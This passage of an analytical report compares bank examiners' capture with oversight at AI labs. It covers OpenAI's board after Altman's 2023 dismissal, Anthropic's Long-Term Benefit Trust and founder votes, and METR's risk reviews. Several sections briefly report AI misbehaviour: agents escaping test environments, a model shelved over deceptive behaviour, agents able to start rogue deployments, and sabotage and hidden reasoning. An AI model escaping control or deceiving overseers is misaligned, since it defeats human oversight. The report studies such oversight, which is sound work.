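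GAO (2024) interviewed 109 examiners from the federal banking agencies. Several described managers who overrode their view of a bank without consulting the examination team or giving adequate reasons. The FDIC disagreed with GAO's recommendation to rotate case managers. GAO did not compare results under managers who rotated and managers who stayed, so its argument relies on these accounts and on the general risk of familiarity. The closest measurement of that risk is still the small drop in reported violations that Short and colleagues found when auditors returned to the same factory.

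The OCC tried a different remedy and began moving its resident examiners out of the banks. It stopped during Donald Trump's first presidency, when the agency's head, Joseph Otting, called the move "not practical", according to Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners*.

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) suggests that moving examiners farther from banks can do harm. After the OCC closed some of its local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. If closeness had mainly made examiners lenient, the banks should have become safer. The study is good evidence for the value of local knowledge, but it doesn't settle where examiners should work, because the closed offices were near the banks rather than inside them, and experienced staff may also leave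 the agency when an office closes.

### A later job at the bank

Like AI evaluators, bank examiners who hope for a later job could become more lenient, or stricter to show their skill. There is evidence of leniency in credit ratings. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before moving, they gave their future employers inflated ratings, judged against other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

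Among bank regulators, by contrast, the evidence suggests that leniency doesn't earn people private jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced careers through publicly available CVs. They found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if leniency earned them those jobs. The researchers, who also worked on the study of alternating supervisors, concluded that banks were probably paying for knowledge of the rules. This also creates a problem, because it gives regulators a reason to prefer complicated rules that make their knowledge valuable.

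The two studies may both be right. The CV study looked at overall flows of workers, so it could miss a few examiners who did favours for a particular bank. Banks also need more compliance staff when enforcement increases, so they would hire regulators away however strict those regulators had been. The rating study could compare an analyst's judgment of a future employer with someone else's judgment of the same company. A similar comparison for examiners would require knowing where they went, and in 2017 GAO found that the Federal Reserve did not systematically record departing employees' next employers.

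Existing rules cover the most obvious conflicts of interest. Federal Reserve examiners generally may not own bank shares or seek loans from the institutions they examine, and they must stay out of any matter that would directly affect a company they are negotiating a job with. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who had broad responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last 12 months at the agency can't take a paid position at that bank for a year after leaving. Nuclear inspectors fall under the general law on former federal employees, which stops them from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled but does not bar them from taking the job.

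A one-year ban makes it harder for a bank to reward a particular examiner, but other banks can still hire that person immediately. Examiners therefore keep most of their incentive to build a reputation in the industry, whether for leniency or for skill. A hiring ban also does not cut ties between former colleagues. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that, in a separate case, a former Goldman employee admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed.

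## OpenAI's board since November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him. Researchers who study co-opted boards expect a good monitor to do this. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. Their successors now oversee both Altman and the company's safety decisions.

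### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital but left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft later invested $13 billion but got no vote on who the directors were. Directors could add or remove members by majority vote, and *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the crisis, describes the board as "answerable only to itself".

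The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. On paper, they could fire the chief executive or hold back a profitable product even if investors lost money.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

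Much of the public evidence about this board comes from a 2026 trial at which several former directors and executives testified. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. An advisory jury sided with the company and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. They often didn't. According to Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

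### Five days in November

Toner says the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever also spoke to the other independent directors, and at least one of them asked for supporting screenshots. He then wrote a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

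On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman was removed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Witnesses later described a pattern of behaviour, which McCauley said included lies and resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

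By Sunday, Altman was open to returning but wanted existing directors removed. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not done so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was leading the talks. On Monday he announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which gave everyone else at OpenAI another place they could work. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter calling the board incapable of overseeing the company. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

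Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

The directors' legal powers never changed during those five days. They lost because nearly everyone they had authority over seemed ready to leave.

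New board members Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the old board's dismissal of Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, declared full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but had moved quickly and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

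WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is far from clearing him, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, were not neutral, because they had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (2024) reports.

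### Who chose the new directors

These people have served on the nonprofit's board since Altman's return:

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Quora | 2018 | |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Salesforce | Nov 2023 | |
| Larry Summers | US Treasury, Harvard | Nov 2023 | Nov 2025 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | 2015, again Mar 2024 | |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Gates Foundation | Mar 2024 | |
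| Nicole Seligman | Sony | Mar 2024 | |
| Fidji Simo | Instacart | Mar 2024 | By June 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | US Army | June 2024 | |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | Aug 2024 | |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investing | Jan 2025 | |
| David Vélez | Nubank, a digital bank | July 2026 | |
| Robin Vince | BNY, a bank | July 2026 | |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | Sept 2026 | |

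Taylor and Summers joined the board through a negotiation in which the outgoing directors vetted candidates while Altman and Microsoft pressed their own views. In a text thread from November 2023, shown to the jury in 2026, Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed possible directors. GeekWire reports that one of the executives, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Greene did not join. Fortune (2023) wrote at the time that Altman had "secured a more favorable board". The texts show that Altman discussed candidates, but not that he picked Taylor or Summers.

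When Altman returned, he and Taylor told staff that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo had the job of building a larger board. The board elected Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo in March 2024. In its announcements, OpenAI didn't say who had proposed them, or who had proposed Vélez, Vince and Christiano. Altman has been on the board for every appointment since the March 2024 elections. He had also recruited a director before the crisis. Shivon Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023, testified that Altman had invited her to join, according to Local News Matters (2026).

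Simo left the board's side of the table altogether. In 2025 she took a job running OpenAI's applications business, reporting to Altman.

### Two ways to count co-option

Co-option depends on when the current chief executive took office, and Altman has taken office twice. The first time was in 2019, after D'Angelo and McCauley had joined the board but before Toner joined in 2021. The second was in November 2023. The figures again include Altman in the board's size but do not count him as co-opted. The last row assumes that nobody has left since June 2026, so the three newest directors bring the total to eleven.

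| Board | Co-option since 2019 | Co-option since Altman's return |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | 1/6 = 0.17 | |
| On Altman's return | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0/3 = 0 |
| March 2024 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Late 2026 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 8/11 = 0.73 |

The two counts now differ only over Taylor, who arrived with Altman rather than after him. On either count, the share of co-opted directors is far above the 47 percent average in Coles and colleagues' sample. D'Angelo is the only independent director who joined before Altman was first appointed, so non-co-opted independence is 1/11, or 0.09, down from 2/6, or 0.33, before Altman's dismissal.

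The old board's behavior was consistent with the research. Only one of its directors, Toner, was co-opted, and the board removed a chief executive it distrusted. But Toner also voted to remove him, and a single case can't confirm a general pattern.

The board is so small that one person can noticeably change these measures. If D'Angelo left and nobody replaced him, co-option since 2019 would rise to 9/10 and non-co-opted independence would fall to zero, even though the other ten directors and their opinions would be the same.

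Appointment dates also don't show what those opinions are. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, counts as co-opted. Yet when he joined the board, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). A chief executive who wanted a board that wouldn't criticize the company would be unlikely to choose him. The score is better read as a reason to ask who proposed each director, which OpenAI could disclose but so far hasn't.

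### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, therefore helped advise the board on whether his own company's safety practices were good enough. Nakasone and Kolter joined the committee that summer.

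In September 2024 Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Kolter, a machine learning professor, became its chair. Peters quotes OpenAI as saying that the committee would now, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have the authority to delay one until safety concerns were addressed. That wording leaves some doubt about what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board didn't. Later press reports describe the committee's authority as final.

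Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the directors who replaced the old board lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The appointments of Kolter and Christiano partly address that criticism, unlike those of Vélez and Vince, two bank chief executives who joined while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027.

The committee took on more legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan for about a year, and OpenAI made commitments to get it through:

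- The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety across the whole company, with the power to halt a release.
- The committee's chair may not be a voting director of the Group, and a second Foundation director had to be in the same position within a year.
- On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

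Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and have observer seats at the Group. The other nine directors sit on both boards, according to OpenAI's *Our structure* and the later appointment notices. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The overlap also means that the Foundation's power to replace the Group's directors is held mostly by those directors themselves. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself as head of the business. Altman replied that he had "no current plans to do so", as Field and Lopatto reported from the courtroom.

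Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, welcomed the power to halt releases but noted that the Foundation's right to fire the Group's directors is not exclusive. It argued that how OpenAI uses the structure may matter more than the legal terms. Outsiders have so far seen little of how OpenAI uses it. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Kolter made no public comment after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026, and that OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view.

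### Would this board dismiss him again?

A board rebuilt after a failed dismissal seems unlikely to try another. Three years without a dismissal are weak evidence for that prediction, because most boards go three years without firing anyone. If a strict board had a one-in-ten chance of dismissing Altman in any given year, it would still keep him for all three years with a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A captured board that would never dismiss him would keep him with a probability of 1, so the record is only about 1.4 times as likely under a captured board as under a strict one.

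Coles and colleagues studied how boards respond to poor results, but OpenAI has had no poor results by the usual commercial measures. Its valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the trial. The board came closest to a real test in March 2024, when it had the old directors' complaints and WilmerHale's findings and unanimously kept Altman. But a board with no loyalty to him might also have kept him, because most of the staff had recently sided with him.

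Better appointments wouldn't solve this problem. Even a completely independent director would know that dismissing Altman could cause most of the staff to leave. The restructuring has added a financial reason for restraint. The Foundation held 26 percent of the Group in October 2025, a stake that OpenAI's lawyers valued at about $200 billion during the trial. If dismissing Altman reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. OpenAI argues, correctly, that the stake gives the Foundation the means to pursue its mission, but it also means that the Foundation loses money whenever its decisions alarm investors.

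### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A board that is unwilling to dismiss a chief executive can still be willing to stop a product. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". The company's safety policy required the slowdown. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

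On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The headline of a second report, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), gives a more specific reason. This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a finished model for safety reasons.

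It is not publicly clear whether the committee or management made the decision. Reuters reported an explanation from Saachi Jain, who leads safety work inside the company. That would fit a decision by management, but managers would probably also announce a decision made by the committee.

If management withdrew the model before the committee had to rule on it, the episode is evidence that managers were cautious, and the committee's veto remains untested. If the committee overruled managers who wanted to go ahead, then a heavily co-opted board has refused its chief executive something valuable. Even so, the refusal would have harmed OpenAI far less than dismissing him. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within two months, while the attempt to remove Altman nearly led most of its staff to leave.

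## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to let outsiders elect and remove a majority of its board. The trust has seats for five trustees, who don't sit on the board themselves. At OpenAI, by contrast, existing directors, including Sam Altman, choose new ones. Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial interest in the company, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders.

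### What the trust can do

The trust holds a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, this share lets the trust elect a majority of the board but gives it no vote on other shareholder matters. In practice, the trust fills four of the seven seats.

The trustees cannot give the company orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it, but to stop the release they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

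The Class T share also has no economic rights, so Anthropic's trust would lose no money if it elected directors who dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The OpenAI Foundation would lose billions if dismissing Altman hurt OpenAI's value.

### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The table lists everyone who has served on the board since the trust elected its first director in May 2024. The third column shows who elected each of them under the rules that applied before Anthropic went public in November 2026.

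| Director | Background | Elected by | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder, chief executive | Common shareholders | 2021 | |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Co-founder, president, Dario's sister | Common shareholders | 2021 | |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | Preferred shareholders | 2023 | |
| Jay Kreps | Confluent, a software company | Trust | May 2024 | May 2026 |
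| Reed Hastings | Netflix | Trust | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell | Microsoft, General Motors, Trump White House | Trust | Feb 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan | Novartis, a drug company | Trust | Apr 2026 | |

The trust received its Class T stock in May 2023, a year before it elected Kreps. Anthropic had promised that the trust would be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given directors chosen by the trust a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, checked and concluded that Anthropic had "kinda" kept its promise.

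The majority was short-lived because Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have replaced him immediately, but the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to go public in late October.

For those five months, the board consisted of the trust's three directors and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote the rest of the board even if they all agreed. Amodei would have had a conflict on a motion to dismiss him, but a three-three split would presumably still have left him in office. The delay came while Anthropic was redesigning its governance for the stock market, though the reason may only be that good directors are hard to find.

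### Trustees who choose trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a search that lasted about a year. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees themselves vote on who comes next. Nine people have served:

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative, earlier GiveWell | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | By Oct 2026 |
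| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures, a charity group | 2023 | By Oct 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, a research institute | 2023 | Dec 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | Apr 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
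| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | Oct 2026 | |

Christiano is the same researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

The company's board therefore picked only one of the four trustees serving in October 2026. Management is still involved, though. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic described the trustees as choosing successors "in consultation with Anthropic". Outsiders don't know whether that consultation is a courtesy or an informal veto.

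Self-selection can also preserve a bias from the first round. If Anthropic's board favoured people it found congenial in 2023, those people may have looked for colleagues like themselves when they chose the next trustees. The trustees' backgrounds are some evidence against this, though people with different careers can still share an attitude to the company. Three of the first five came from global health or the effective altruism movement, which has many followers in AI safety, while the newer trustees come from national security, law, central banking and physics.

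No outside body chooses or dismisses trustees. Only the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who worked on the design. The public, whom the trust is meant to protect, can't enforce them.

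Trustees serve one-year terms and choose who fills each seat, so a trustee who annoys the others can be replaced within a year. This arrangement protects trustees from management better than from each other.

### Equity, friendships and a job at the company

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment that trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. This restriction covers stock that trustees hold directly, so a trustee could presumably still own a fund that buys Anthropic shares, although that is a much weaker incentive than a personal stake.

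A ban on equity also doesn't cover personal ties. Shah was a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and later joined Anthropic. Hwang and Kim found that conventional tests of board independence miss social ties of this kind, though the connection doesn't show that Shah is lenient.

Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. He left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). During his roughly seven months as a trustee, the trust elected Narasimhan to the board and Bernanke as a trustee. A senior American bank examiner with comparable responsibility for a bank would have had to wait a year before taking a paid job there.

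There's no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced any of Cuéllar's decisions, but the other trustees now know that such a move is possible. Senior jobs at Anthropic normally come with shares, so banning trustees from owning stock while they serve is less of a protection if they can go straight into one of those jobs. A cooling-off period would close this gap without making recruitment much harder, because the trust has only five seats and, unlike an evaluator that needs scarce technical staff, can fill them from many professions.

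### The founders' 50.1 percent

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve special voting stock for its founders. The resulting Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

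Before the listing, investors holding preferred stock elected one of those three directors. The founders can now decide all three seats, so ordinary investors have lost the only seat they could fill by themselves.

The founders' voting power is far larger than their stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.7 billion between them, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. They would keep the Class F vote even if they gave away nearly all of their shares.

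If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share ends once the holding company has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

In its filing, Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders who want faster profits can't vote the founders out. This protects the company's safety commitments as long as the founders believe in them, but it also removes one of the few ways to correct the company if they stop.

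### The fourth seat

The trust can't freely appoint or remove one of its four directors, the "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Employees vote with another special class of stock that the co-founders don't hold.

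This check matters because the trust has a majority of only one. Without the designated seat, it is sure of three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

At OpenAI, nearly all employees sided with Altman against the board. Employees often own stock and work for the executives whom a strict director would challenge, so they are not neutral. Anthropic's employees might still side with the trust, especially if they shared its worries about safety.

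Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on its nominating committee. American stock exchanges normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, and Reuters reports that the company is using the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The trust's control of the board has thus allowed a senior executive to help decide when employees should review the trust's choices.

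### Who can change the rules

The Harvard article describes three ways to amend the trust's terms as they stood in 2023. The charter, a separate document, protected the Class T share, and loops describes that protection as it stood just before the listing.

| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| Trust's terms | Trustees and shareholders |
| Trust's terms, until the trust could elect a majority | Trustees and directors |
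| Trust's terms, without the trustees' consent | A supermajority of shareholders |
| Conversion of the Class T share into ordinary stock | The trust, plus supermajorities of several classes of shareholders |

The 2023 article calls the third route a failsafe for shareholders against the trustees. It gives no percentages for the required supermajority, but says the threshold would rise over time because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and to need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

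The counting rule now matters a great deal. If the founders' Class F votes count toward the supermajority, the other shareholders together have only 49.9 percent and cannot reach it without the founders. The founders would need another 16.6 points, a third of the remaining votes, to reach two-thirds, or 34.9 points, about 70 percent of the remaining votes, to reach 85 percent. The failsafe meant for investors would in effect serve the founders instead. If the rule requires approval from each class of stock, or excludes Class F, outside investors keep more of their power.

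According to a paper that Fortune (2026) discussed before the listing, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but hasn't resolved the conflict between mission and investors. Fortune's article calls an investor supermajority's power to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this before the filing. In early October 2026, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article translated in Bilanz, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

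### What the trustees get to know

The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust could then try to stop the action through the directors it had elected. Bilanz also describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which is a stronger power than this charter gave it.

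Advance notice protects the trust from being surprised by a sale, but trustees depend mostly on what Anthropic's staff and directors choose to show them when judging whether a safety test was any good. OpenAI's old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Anthropic's trustees are a step further from the company than those directors were, so they could be even more dependent on it for information. METR's access to Anthropic's internal records could help if its evaluators can take concerns straight to the trust.

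The trustees also have limited expertise in AI safety. None of the four serving in October 2026 had made a career in it. The board's safety and risk committee then consisted of Narasimhan, a drug company's chief executive, and Liddell, a former finance chief. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke and Stubbs are also new to the trust and may need time to learn the job. Resident nuclear inspectors said they needed a year or two to learn a single plant.

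### Comparison with co-opted boards

Anthropic's board looks heavily co-opted when measured by appointment date. Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, and four of the six directors serving in October 2026 joined later. The board's co-option score is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, and its non-co-opted independence is zero. Companies still run by their founder nearly always have figures like these, because no independent directors could have joined under an earlier chief executive.

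The score assumes that a chief executive has some influence over every appointment, which the trust is meant to prevent. Trustees elected three of those four directors and investors elected the fourth. The 0.67 is a fair description if the trustees mostly approved names that management suggested, but if they chose freely, none of the four owes the seat to Amodei. Ferri and colleagues' work on who recommends directors suggests that Anthropic could easily help clarify this by disclosing who first proposed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

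Italy's minority-elected directors are a closer comparison to the trust's directors than most American board members are, because neither group depends on the people in charge for its seats. Italian minority directors usually lose contested votes, but the trust's directors can win one when all four of their seats are full and they vote together.

### No public disputes

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. It hasn't publicly rejected a director whom management wanted, removed a director it had chosen or objected to a model's release. A captured trust would have this record, but so would one whose objections led managers to change a plan before anyone outside heard about it. So would one that has so far agreed with management for good reason.

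The trust addresses the public in one regular document, Anthropic's annual account of how well it is serving its mission. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, though Anthropic publishes the report and the company's president wrote the foreword. Readers could still learn a lot from a commentary that listed the decisions on which the trust gave advice and how often Anthropic followed the advice. The trust could provide this without naming products or giving away secrets.

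## METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has had more access to Anthropic than the company's own trustees, who see mostly what the company chooses to show them. METR staff have read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports and questioned its employees. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had access similar to an employee's.

METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation, according to METR's *Updates*. Earlier that year the team had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release.

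METR corrected people who had concluded that it audited the labs. It said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that nobody should think of GPT-4 or Claude as audited. The tests had been informal pilots, and METR's main aim was to develop methods that governments, labs or other evaluators could use. Its staff worried that, without a correction, people would assume METR was watching every lab and would warn them of anything alarming. They also thought the labs' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity.

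### The first review of a risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, defined as harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company asked METR to review the argument. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the argument relied on, but could not publish the answers.

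METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. METR assessed 16 of the report's claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be doing some harmful reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where Anthropic's tests would catch it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and a few of those were new. METR explained that Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues before publishing its report. A reviewer should hope for such fixes, but the list would also shrink if the reviewer softened its criticism, and readers who see only the final version can't tell which happened.

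In 2026, METR made it easier to check whether a criticism disappeared because Anthropic fixed the problem. That March, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. It did the same in May for a report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

In 2025 Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions it planned to make to its own report. METR found them small and justified, mostly because the redacted details would have helped competitors. METR asked for a summary of one set of redactions that mattered to its conclusions, and Anthropic added some detail to the public version.

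### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's next project covered four companies. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before answering. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report, which came out in May.

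METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make one that would be hard to stop.

None of the companies could veto the public report. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit evaluation reports for a company's approval. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without anyone being told, at any point before it approved the release of its information. It could also redact anything non-public about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies redacted some colourful details that supported METR's main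 claims, and METR did not mention those redactions.

METR said it had accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This had affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. METR had offered the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment.

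Any careful author cuts weak claims, but METR's account suggests that it might have kept a flattering claim that was just as weak. METR stands by its conclusions, and its admission doesn't show that any of them is wrong. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Letting companies withdraw silently could mislead readers even if METR wrote nothing false. Suppose eight companies start an assessment, two have a serious problem, and one of those two withdraws. The public report then covers seven companies, one of which has a problem, so the rate appears to be 14 percent when it is really 25. There's no sign that any company withdrew from METR's pilot, but the arrangement was designed so that a withdrawal wouldn't be visible.

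### What METR depends on

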